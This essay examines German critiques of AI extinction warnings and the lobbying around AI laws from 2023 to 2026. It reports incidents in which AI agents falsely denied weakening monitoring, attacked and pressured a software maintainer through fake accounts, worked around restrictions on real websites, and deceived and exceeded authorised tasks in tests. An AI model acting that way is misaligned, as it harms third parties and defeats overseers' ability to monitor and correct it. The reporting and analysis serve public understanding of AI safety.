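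One of the two OpenAI agents falsely denied having weakened the monitoring. By Rehak's definition, this was a lie only if the agent somehow held the correct information and gave the false answer because of what that answer would achieve. The published account does not show whether it did. A model that produces plausible text might deny a fault simply because people usually do.

A British test from July 2026 is harder to explain away. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, given internet access and with safeguards against hacking turned off, submitted malicious code to a real software project, then set up fake accounts to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test, said that no harm resulted and replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real and uninvolved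 person did not make it attack less often. Asked separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful, but this judgement did not keep it from attacking.

Rehak claims that these systems have no internal representation at all, but researchers had evidence against this before he wrote. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the board position from the network's internal activity, and when they changed that activity, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. Anthropic now runs monitors that partly rely on translating a model's internal activity into words, although Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that the method is not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

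None of this shows that a model has a mind, or that it intends to deceive as a swindler does. A defender of Rehak can with good reason reserve the word "lie" for beings with a conscience. The maintainer who receives messages from invented people faces the same problem whichever word is used. The safety question is whether a system tends to create false impressions when they help it complete a task, and engineers can measure that without settling what consciousness is. Rehak's practical advice still holds, and complaints belong with the British institute, which had switched off the safeguards, and with Anthropic, which had built the model.

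### Agency, responsibility and goals

All these premises rest on Rehak's demanding definition of agency, which includes responsibility as well as intention and conscious choice. The best defence of this definition is moral. We call somebody an agent when we can ask them for reasons and hold them to account. A court cannot question or punish a language model, and a company that presents its product as an independent actor may be able to avoid responsibility for what the product does. If a model refuses a woman a loan, she should be able to dispute the decision with the bank.

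The argument for extinction risk works without agency of this kind. It requires only a system that picks steps leading to a result, adapts them when circumstances change and tries another way when one is blocked. Rehak nearly grants this. He explains that engineers originally used "autonomous" to mean more flexible about the means. People set the goals and rules, he writes, and "then the system dynamically pursues the given tasks". Bengio worries about what happens when such a system is very capable, chooses the means entirely by itself and works under rules that have gaps.

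Such gaps appeared during 2026. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the effects minimal. Such restrictions are among the rules that Rehak says people set from outside, and Claude bypassed them in pursuing its task.

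Rehak's own comparison counts against the claim, sometimes made, that talking about a machine's goals excuses its owner. When organisations deploy AI, he writes, the questions are new but not fundamentally different from those that arose when organisations began to use cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs. Unlike cement, a sniffer dog has goals, and it can bite a traveller although its handler never wanted it to. The dog's goals do not make it legally responsible in the handler's place. The police train the dog, keep it on a leash and pay for the damage, and they can do this sensibly only because they accept that the dog wants things.

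Matzner (2025), writing from outside the institute, makes a related argument in *Why we should abandon the term Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper for the German Chapter of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). He discusses the best-known thought experiment about runaway machines, in which a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips turns much of the world into paperclips and fights the people who try to switch it off. Matzner replies that such a machine could hardly count as superintelligent, which assumes that great intelligence would include good sense about ends. Weizenbaum assumed the opposite when he warned about instrumental reason, meaning reasoning about how to reach an end without asking whether the end is good. The paperclip machine is an extreme case of instrumental reason, so readers of Weizenbaum should be less inclined than most to call it inconceivable.

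Matzner is more convincing on responsibility. Some philosophers see a gap when an unsupervised program causes harm, since neither the machine nor the absent operator seems to blame. Matzner denies that this gap exists, arguing that people remain responsible for what they set in motion and should bear more responsibility if they fail to understand or control it. This is a severe rule for laboratories that cannot explain their own agents' conduct. In a reply published with the paper, Martin Grundmann doubted that the word "intelligence" is wholly wrong. He wrote that AI systems have properties that people would once have called intelligent, and that nobody can pick out the individual algorithms in large language models any more.

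A goal-directed system could cause extinction only if it could also hide, gain resources and resist people trying to stop it. The evaluation group METR gave Rehak's conclusion some support in October 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the assessment was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and the training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, Rehak was correct not to expect extinction from the systems of his time, but largely for reasons other than his own. METR's review also counts against his belief that the methods for controlling such systems are ready and only political will is missing.

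### The brochure and its "new" artificial intelligentsia

The institute does not appear to have taken an institutional position on the extinction warnings, in 2026 or earlier. The closest to one is the brochure *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen Mythos und Kritik*, which Christian Strippel wrote and the institute published in September 2024 with Berlin's state centre for civic education. The brochure is for general readers and makes a historical case against prophecies.

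Strippel starts with the funding proposal that John McCarthy and his colleagues wrote in 1955. They expected that within two months they would make real progress on machines that improve themselves and solve problems reserved for people. In the 1960s Herbert Simon predicted that computers would soon explain and simulate the behaviour of all human beings. In 1988 Hans Moravec predicted that people would upload their minds to computers and become immortal. Strippel writes that none of these predictions has come true, but that Sam Altman, Google's Ray Kurzweil and Hinton talk in much the same way today. He therefore groups them as a "new artificial intelligentsia". He concludes that people have always projected their hopes and fears onto AI.

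The record of missed dates is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a year, but a weaker reason to think the event will never come. Simon's forecast about chess, for example, came true thirty years late. Much of what McCarthy's group hoped for has also arrived since Strippel wrote. AI now solves open problems that people had failed to solve, writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so machines have at least begun to help improve themselves.

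The grouping is also unfair to Hinton. Simon, Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to what they predicted, and Altman's forecast advertises his company's product. Hinton, as Strippel reports, left a senior post at Google because he had come to see AI as an existential threat. Elsewhere in the brochure, Strippel writes with evident respect about Józef Rotblat, the physicist who left the atomic bomb project in 1944 once it was clear that the Nazis would not have a bomb. He does not make the obvious comparison with Hinton.

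Strippel's most interesting argument is that a prediction can do harm now even if it is false. For years, he writes, companies have announced that robots and drones will soon deliver parcels. Delivery times did shrink, but according to him this was because couriers worked faster to avoid being replaced by machines. He gives no evidence that the announcements, rather than ordinary competition between delivery firms, put the pressure on the couriers. If he is right, extinction talk could in principle do harm in the same way, though one would have to explain whose behaviour it changes and how.

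Strippel does not dismiss the May 2023 statement. In his chapter on military technology, he reports it as a comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, which he says suggests itself because both have civilian and military uses and both burden their makers with a moral decision. In his chapter on social risks, he goes further than most of the people who signed the warnings. He asks whether we should gamble with democracy just to produce texts and pictures at the push of a button. He thinks Weizenbaum would probably have said no and advised against developing the technology any further, whereas the March letter asked for a six-month pause.

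### Floyd's experiments with ChatGPT

Christiane Floyd, a pioneer of computer science in Germany who co-founded FIfF with Weizenbaum and others, took a more practical approach. In January 2023 she gave the opening talk of the institute's celebrations for Weizenbaum's hundredth birthday, and later that year the institute's journal published her essay. *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* (Floyd, 2023) looks at chatbots from the standpoint of someone who wants to use them. Floyd questioned ChatGPT over several rounds, thinking about its answers before asking again, and judged them by their accuracy, structure, context, perspective and bias.

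Floyd's central observation was that ChatGPT mixes clear, precise results with arbitrary misinformation and never makes plain the limits of its competence. This is better evidence for the hype claim than a definition of understanding, because anyone can repeat the test and the result can change. But it is one expert's experience with one early system, and models have improved a great deal since. The hype that astonished her was the enthusiasm after ChatGPT's release. Her finding counts directly against people who trusted the program as a reference work, but it counts against the extinction warnings only to the extent that the people who issued them had been impressed by the same fluent answers. Bengio reasoned about future systems that work out their own means, so a chatbot's errors in 2023 were irrelevant to his argument.

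### The Karlsruhe review of 81 papers

Rehak criticised the warnings without examining the literature behind them. Three researchers with ties to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology later examined it. On 27 September 2024, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of academic journals, for English-language publications that combine AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". The search returned 233 entries, 45 of them duplicates. They read the remaining 188 abstracts, kept 110 articles, and dropped 29 of those on closer reading. At least two of the three read each of the remaining 81 articles, using a shared list of questions about how the writers define AI, how they deal with time and probability, and which material and social conditions they consider.

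The reviewers found that many of the papers treat people and machines as rivals and take success in games and benchmarks as a measure of general ability. A considerable share tie the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or self-awareness, and simply assume that machines will acquire these. One writer expects AI to develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". The reviewers conclude that AGI, as these papers use the term, is closer to a mindset than a theory.

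They were equally critical of the numbers, which they argue make guesses look precise. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, another puts the chance of AGI within the next few years at 5 per cent, and a third suggests that building AI on language models could reduce the likelihood of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. Hardly any paper mentioned the chips, money, electricity, owners or politics on which any future AI depends. Among the few exceptions, David Thorstad pointed to physical limits on shrinking transistors and to the falling productivity of research, and one commentator compared a runaway AI to the corporate economy, which already steers people in pursuit of a return on capital.

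This is the best evidence that Rehak was criticising a view that some scholars actually hold. They base their warnings on machines becoming conscious, and his objections to consciousness in computers apply directly to them. But the reviewers' complaint also applies to Rehak, because he too makes consciousness and emotions part of what AGI means. Both he and the papers the reviewers criticise tie the danger to a property that nobody can measure.

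Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their two databases do not cover everything and that critics of the warnings seem to publish elsewhere. The same applies to those who issue the warnings, and that gap matters more. As they note, blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, and Bengio explained his reasoning in 2023 on his own website, which the databases do not index. The reviewers chose peer-reviewed journals because they assumed these hold arguments to a higher standard, but they found the standard low. That finding is evidence about the journals, but it leaves open whether the strongest version of the argument is any better.

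The search terms narrow the review further, because they would miss a paper that measures whether a model evades its monitors but never uses the words "existential risk" or "rogue AI". The reviewers report their results as "many", "few" or "a considerable proportion", without counts, so a reader cannot tell whether a quarter of the papers appeal to sentience or most of them do. The review also contains some small errors. It states that longtermists value future people more highly than the living, but longtermists usually argue that future people count too and may be very numerous. It also credits the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to carry the extinction agenda into American politics, although Rehak cites his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* as an example of the opposite, utopian exaggeration.

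The passage about benchmarks has aged worst. The reviewers discuss Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many disciplines, whose name they find needlessly menacing. They warn against inferring general ability from a test score. In early 2025 the best model answered 8 per cent of the questions correctly, according to the exam's makers, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, working with tools. The warning still applies to that figure, since a high exam mark does not show what a system can do in the world. It applies much less to the algorithm for connecting networks or the break-in at the simulated company, because neither task had an answer key.

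Bareis and colleagues end by suggesting that readers of an AI forecast ask whether it relies on consciousness or similar criteria, whether it treats growth as a given, whether it takes account of resources and ownership, and who stands to gain from the attention. These are sensible questions, and readers should also ask them of forecasts that AI will not bring the predicted changes. Rehak does well on ownership, which he discusses at length, but badly on consciousness, because he never says what a system would have to do to change his mind.

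## The charge that extinction talk serves American companies, 2023 to 2026

Rainer Rehak only hinted that companies profit from talk of AGI. Outside computer science, journalists, campaigners and philosophers have said outright that talk of extinction serves someone's interests, and by 2026 a version of this claim was on the German bestseller lists. These critics disagree about who benefits. Most say the companies that build AI, some say the billionaires who fund research on extinction, and the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff says a political movement.

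### AlgorithmWatch's two versions

Kayser-Bril, whose essay for AlgorithmWatch compares AI firms with cigarette makers, bases his argument on timing. Until a few years ago, he writes, politicians who spoke of AI risks meant proven harms such as discrimination, and neither American government documents from 2016 nor European ones from 2021 mentioned the collapse of society. He argues that executives shifted the discussion to collapse in spring 2023, while the EU was negotiating a law that threatened their profits. He adds that Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a system of passenger capsules that existed only in theory, to stop a planned high-speed railway in California.

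Both pieces of evidence are weak. The White House's main report on AI, from October 2016, did describe a scenario in which superintelligent machines leave humanity extinct, although the officials who wrote it thought this scenario should have little effect on current policy. California started building its railway in 2015 and continued, so whatever Musk intended, he did not stop it. Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" on his blog in February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI and more than seven years before ChatGPT. He may have been exaggerating then too, but he had no AI product to sell and no European law to fend off.

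The tobacco comparison also shows that similar evidence of intent is missing for AI companies. Historians know what cigarette makers intended because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over their files, including a 1969 memo containing the line "Doubt is our product". The closest equivalent for AI is the correspondence released when Musk sued OpenAI. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should do it first. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote that it would make sense to become less open as the technology advanced, and Musk agreed. So the founders seem to have believed in the danger in private. They also saw early that the danger gave them a reason to keep their science secret, and this secrecy later suited OpenAI when it had competitors.

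AlgorithmWatch had published a milder text seven months before Kayser-Bril's. In the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to making AGI the sole focus. They criticise a style of reasoning they find in longtermism and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how money and effort can do the most good.

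An expected-value calculation multiplies the probability of an outcome by its value. If a measure has a 1 per cent chance of saving a future with a quadrillion people in it, its expected value is ten trillion lives, far more than any hospital could save. Loi and colleagues object that the 1 per cent is a personal judgement collected in surveys, not an observed frequency as with coin tosses. They also object that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights because nobody can put a number on them. They suspect that the method favours dangers with short, easily modelled causes over slower ones, such as human rights violations that weaken democracies until governments can no longer cooperate against any threat. They concede that this last point needs empirical research.

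These are good objections to the calculation, but most extinction warnings do not depend on it. With eight billion people alive now, a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting future people. The complaint about invented probabilities still applies to that figure, but it applies equally to nuclear war, for which nobody has frequencies either.

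Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for a company because it never affects the accounts. Either the AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it does not and profits no longer matter to anyone. Meanwhile, the company can present its safety research as proof of responsibility and avoid answering for its energy use or for chatbots that manipulate their users. The argument holds for research grants and voluntary pledges, but it fails once a government writes the worry into law, because licences, audits and liability rules cost money now, whether or not the catastrophe ever comes. The best test of the claim is therefore how companies responded when legislators proposed such laws.

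### Longtermism reaches a wider public

Newspaper readers in Germany met this critique mostly through Émile Torres, an American philosopher who once wrote for the Future of Life Institute and later became one of longtermism's harshest opponents. Esther Menhard interviewed Torres, then a doctoral candidate in Hanover, for the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org in spring 2023. In the interview, *An odd and peculiar ideology*, Torres explains that Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose 2003 paper inspired the movement, estimated that the universe could hold 10^58 people if most of them lived as computer simulations. A millionth of that is 10^52, so by this reasoning a tiny chance of helping so many people outweighs the certainty of helping the 1.3 billion now in poverty. Bostrom called the world wars and the great epidemics "mere ripples" on the sea of life.

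Torres fears that believers will treat climate change as a minor setback and that some of them will think violence is justified when utopia is at stake. Torres also thinks that longtermism drives research at OpenAI and DeepMind, whose founders see superintelligence as the way to reach that utopia. If so, the warnings and the product come from the same belief. That would explain why people build what they sincerely fear, and there would be less need for the stronger claim that executives warn in order to profit.

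The technology site heise online repeated much of this in its background series *Missing Link*. The series portrays the donors Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as spending millions on AI risk while regarding threats to living people as less urgent. It also mentions that many effective altruists work on global health and poverty, which the debate often omits. But it wrongly credits Bostrom with developing effective altruism, which grew mainly out of the work of the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. The public broadcaster Deutschlandfunk also took up the theme in *Tech Bro Topia*, a podcast about the thinking behind AI hype and doomsday scenarios.

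A text from the opposite political camp blames the same donors. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to the liberal party FDP and usually wary of regulation, advises readers to follow the money. The foundation's text *The Discourse on Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* says that Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried built up the debate with hundreds of millions of dollars, and it describes the big AI companies as opponents of regulation. The charge against the donors is separate from the charge against the companies, and evidence for one can count against the other.

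Neither heise nor the foundation mentions that all three donors the foundation names owned part of Anthropic, which warns about extinction and sells AI. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz took part in that round, and Bankman-Fried's firms invested about half a billion dollars in 2022. All three men had worried about AI before they invested, so that worry may have led them to invest. Even so, of all the facts heise and the foundation could have cited, these stakes would help their case most, because they point to a concrete conflict of interest.

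### Mühlhoff's book and the American right

The critique of extinction talk has reached more German readers through Rainer Mühlhoff's *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus* ("Artificial Intelligence and the New Fascism"), published in July 2025, than through any other text. Mühlhoff is a mathematician and philosopher who teaches the ethics of AI in Osnabrück. By 10 November 2026 the book had spent 50 weeks on *Der Spiegel*'s paperback bestseller list, according to Mühlhoff's *New Book "AI and the New Fascism"*, and it had won the Friedrich Ebert Foundation's prize for the political book of the year. He had also given a keynote on the theme at the Weizenbaum Institute.

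Mühlhoff's central thesis, as the Innsbruck political scientist Walli (2025) quotes it in his review, is that the fascist potential of the new American right comes from its alliance with elitist technology ideologies, with AI at the center. Mühlhoff takes these ideologies from TESCREAL, a list by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. He describes public hype about AI as a "shrill alternation" between visions of annihilation and fantasies of salvation, a phrase that the Berlin anti-fascist archive apabiz repeats in *Extrem rechte Perspektiven auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

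Mühlhoff is strongest on what governments already do with AI. Mokre explains one of the best ideas in Mühlhoff's book in a review for the Vienna Chamber of Labour, *Künstliche Intelligenz und der neue Faschismus*. An official who withdraws somebody's unemployment benefit has to decide that person's case, and the person can appeal. A program bases the decision on how people in the same statistical group behaved in the past, so the decision becomes a prediction about the case. Mühlhoff calls AI a technology for sorting people. On Swiss television in November 2026, he again called the merging of technology companies with the state a real danger (Mühlhoff, *Bei SRF Sternstunde Philosophie*, 2026).

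The reviewers found the theory weaker than the examples. Mühlhoff calls anything fascist that rejects democracy, is ready to use violence and uses technology as an instrument of power. Walli complains that he largely ignores decades of research on fascism, including work on the longing for national rebirth, which many historians consider essential to it. Mokre finds the definition too broad to distinguish fascists from other right-wing movements, or even right from left. He also points out that followers of the TESCREAL ideas play only marginal roles in the industry and in Trump's government, and thinks money and personal ties matter more. *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt* (Kremers 2026), in the left-wing magazine *Jacobin*, argues that Mühlhoff lumps together cyberlibertarians, who want as little state as possible, and neoreactionaries, who want an authoritarian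 one, and so cannot explain why the technology elite is moving to the right.

The politicians and investors whom Mühlhoff fears mostly oppose warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" alongside "tech ethics" among the ideas he was fighting, and declared that slowing AI down causes deaths and amounts to murder. Nocun notes in the introduction to her podcast with Mühlhoff that Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, associates AI regulation with the coming of the Antichrist. At the Paris summit of February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and that when a huge established company asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules benefit the public or the company.

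David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, also charged that extinction talk serves company interests, in almost the same words as the German critics. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". This agreement does not make the German critics wrong, and they draw the opposite conclusion, since they want more regulation and Sacks wanted less. But it is hard to maintain that extinction talk is the ideology of the Trump camp when that camp dismisses it as a trick. Musk is the exception who fits Mühlhoff's picture, because he warned of extinction, built AI and ran a department that cut the civil service.

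### How a warning could pay

German texts usually give the interest claim as a single suspicion. It contains at least three different mechanisms, and each predicts something different.

A warning that AI could end the world may work as advertising, because it implies that the technology is powerful. The Markup's *apocalypse not* (2024) applies this argument to Altman, who has a stake in making his technology sound powerful. If the argument is right, companies that issue warnings should attract more money or customers than similar companies that do not, and their warnings should emphasize the technology's power and say little about its defects.

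Extinction talk may also invite rules that only large firms can meet. If so, one would expect the companies that issue warnings to lobby for strict laws that are expensive to follow, small competitors to bear most of the cost, and the companies to keep supporting the law once its details are known.

Finally, extinction warnings may shift blame from companies to machines, which was Judith Simon's complaint about Altman. If so, we would expect executives to describe AI as something that happens to everyone, and their lawyers to fight hardest against liability.

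A company could profit in one of these ways and lose in another. Licensing keeps rivals out but also frightens customers, and a company that advertises its product as uncontrollable gives people reason to ask why it is allowed to sell it.

### Brussels, Berlin and Paris

For a few weeks in 2023 the prediction about rules seemed to come true. On 16 May Altman asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Eight days later in London, on the day of the Bundestag hearing on generative AI, he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within two days, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction with his signature.

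In June, *Time* magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022. In it, the company argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people might put it to high-risk uses. Microsoft and Google had also urged that the strictest duties fall on firms that apply a model, not on its maker. So the companies warned in public about the dangers of the most capable models while lobbying in private to keep the strictest duties off those models. This fits Kayser-Bril's suspicion of duplicity well, but it does not fit a plan to capture the market through strict rules.

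European companies then fought harder than the Americans. In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy agreed on a joint paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large general systems that others build their products on. They proposed that companies regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, said that Europe had to regulate applications and not the technology if it wanted to play in the top league. Negotiators from the European Parliament had already walked out of a meeting over the issue.

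According to Euractiv, an EU politics news service, two start-ups were behind the resistance. Mistral, in Paris, had Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, as an adviser and shareholder. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had close ties to the German government and in the same month announced more than 500 million dollars in funding from investors including Bosch, SAP and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. Neither company used extinction as an argument. Mistral's head, Arthur Mensch, later told the *New York Times* that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it.

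EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023. The deal still imposed binding duties on general-purpose models, but the heaviest apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that then excluded the models of both start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and campaigners at Corporate Europe Observatory accused the start-ups of doing big American companies' work for them. Later that year, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest language models.

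Germany's best-documented case of AI lobbying therefore had nothing to do with extinction talk. National pride and fear of falling behind were enough. The ministers also argued that the law should regulate the uses of AI rather than a model's performance, a principle the GI's AI section later endorsed in 2024. Aleph Alpha's interest in that principle does not show that the GI's professors were wrong or that they wrote on the company's behalf, and the same reasoning applies to the signatories of the extinction warnings.

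A later episode in Brussels supports AlgorithmWatch better. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that helps companies comply with the rules on general models. Its safety chapter covers systemic risks, including loss of control, and its other chapters cover transparency and copyright. Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts harmful to innovation. Loi and colleagues would expect a company to accept rules about catastrophe while refusing rules about the books and pictures it trains on. Meta, which had never signed the extinction statement, rejected the whole code.

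### American state bills

In the United States the warnings led to bills meant to prevent catastrophes, which forced the companies to show whether they wanted regulation. The most ambitious was California's SB 1047 of 2024, co-sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. It would have required developers of models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train to be able to shut them down and to submit to audits. Developers could also have been sued if they neglected precautions and a model then helped cause mass deaths or at least 500 million dollars in damage.

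OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that Congress should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes and then, once legislators had weakened the bill, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it, as did Hinton, Bengio and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI laboratories. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size rather than by where people use them.

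If OpenAI had signed the May 2023 statement to obtain rules that only rich firms could meet, it would have welcomed this bill or tried to make it stricter for smaller firms. The bill's threshold exempted every small developer and put the burden on the richest firms, including OpenAI, whose chief executive had warned of extinction, and Meta, whose leaders had not. A supporter of the interest claim can answer that vague fear is more useful to a company than a specific law, which is probably the best reading of OpenAI's conduct. In May 2025 Altman, who had asked for licences two years earlier, told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

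The table shows where the companies stood on the main measures.

| Measure | For, or accepting it | Against, or seeking to weaken it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general models (2022–2023) | None of the five large American firms campaigned for strict duties | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha, Mistral | Binding duties, heaviest for the largest models |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Anthropic, cautiously, after changes | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Governor vetoed it |
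| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Google, Meta, Microsoft | Anthropic | Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1 |
| EU code of practice (2025) | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic | Meta; xAI signed one chapter | In use |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic | Meta and OpenAI preferred federal rules | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | OpenAI and Anthropic, in its softened form | Investors behind the campaign fund Leading the Future | Takes effect in January 2027 |

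SB 53 replaced the bill that Newsom had vetoed. It requires no audits and creates no new liability for catastrophes, but large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's law is similar. The legislature had passed fines of up to 10 million dollars for a first violation, which Governor Kathy Hochul reduced to one million before she signed. The New York law covers developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

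Anthropic comes closest to fitting the critics' prediction that those who warn also want regulation. It had already published a safety framework, so SB 53 required little new work from it and obliged its competitors to do the same. This is an advantage, but not the exclusion of small firms that the critics describe. A law with a revenue threshold cannot keep those firms out and may well help them. Anthropic also acted against its commercial interests by making enemies in the White House, which awards large contracts.

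The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation. In 2025 Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to start the fund Leading the Future with more than 100 million dollars. The fund attacked Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York bill, when he ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to a group that supports candidates in favour of regulation. ntv's *Hinter den Gefahren einer Superintelligenz steckt eine totalitäre Ideologie* (2026) describes an industry that issues apocalyptic warnings but rejects state regulation. This description fits OpenAI but fits Anthropic poorly, and it contradicts the theory that the companies warn in order to get regulated.

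### Advertising and blame

The idea that fear sells has more support. In February 2023 Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most important, "hopeful, and scary" project in human history. Jascha Bareis of Karlsruhe, one of the reviewers of the academic literature on extinction, quotes this in *Ask Me Anything!*, a study of how ChatGPT became famous. He examined the companies' websites, statements by prominent figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. He identifies four ingredients of the hype: presenting chatbots as sources of knowledge, enjoying their uncanny side, staging a race between giants, and promising either doom or redemption.

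Bareis borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitter" for the people who drive it. A liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter does not care whether a statement is true, only whether it works. The term fits much of what company heads write about the future. But the 19 men on his list of prominent voices include Hinton, Bengio and Toby Ord alongside Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and he offers no reason to think that Hinton or Bengio is indifferent to the truth. His newspaper articles can show whether a warning attracts attention, but not whether its author cares if it is true.

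The order of events also limits how much the advertising theory can explain. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, as Bareis notes, and Microsoft announced its large investment in OpenAI in January 2023, both before either of the 2023 warnings. Mistral raised 385 million euros in December 2023 without any talk of doom. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch obtained in April 2023, Anthropic said that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead to catch. Investors seem to have paid for the prospect of a monopoly. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, fits the advertising theory better. It raised a billion dollars in September 2024 with no product, only the promise that its superintelligence would be safe.

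Musk remains the best single case for calculated motives. The left-wing magazine Wildcat points out that he founded his AI company at the beginning of March 2023, about two weeks before the letter that called for a pause in his rivals' work. But he had been warning about AI in public since 2014, so he could have believed the letter's warning and also welcomed its effect on his competitors.

On blame, the companies' lobbying fits the theory, because they resisted liability most in SB 1047. In February 2025 the European Commission also announced that it would drop its planned directive on AI liability. Yet firms can dodge responsibility without extinction talk. When Musk's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, the episode that opens Mokre's review, Musk said the program had been too eager to please its users. He thus blamed the users and the software without invoking superintelligence.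 The laws that came out of the warnings, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, put duties on "frontier developers", which is an odd result if the warnings were supposed to draw attention away from developers.

### Evidence from 2026

A new wave of warnings began in the late summer of 2026, and German commentators responded in different ways. Drosdowski (2026), in *Welle der KI-Furcht* in the Berlin newspaper taz, notes that more and more companies are warning of a technology they no longer control, and asks whether everyone should now panic. Diez (2026) writes in *KI und Ideologiekritik* that a few people, out of a mixture of hubris and calculation, say they are gambling with everybody's survival, and that the system gives them large sums of money instead of stopping them. He adds that nobody would tolerate this from a group that experimented with anthrax. Diez is as suspicious of the speakers as Kayser-Bril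 is, but he asks why nobody acts on what they say.

Some of the warnings came from people who had quit their jobs. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, said that AI could cause human extinction and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories.

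Resignations are hard to explain if extinction warnings serve the companies' interests. People who resign give up a high salary, and attacking a former employer does not make its product more attractive to a bank or a ministry. In an earlier case, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. People who resign can have motives of their own, such as a book, a new institute or an old quarrel, but these are not the companies' motives.

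OpenAI then gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its makers want. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. A customer who wants an agent to handle invoices will not see these defects as a sign of quality. The decision cost OpenAI money, but not much, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. No one outside the company set the standard or judged whether the second model met it.

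The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is much closer to what the critics would predict. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. As with the sentence of May 2023, executives could sign it to show concern without giving anything up. But the governments that signed had the power to ask for more.

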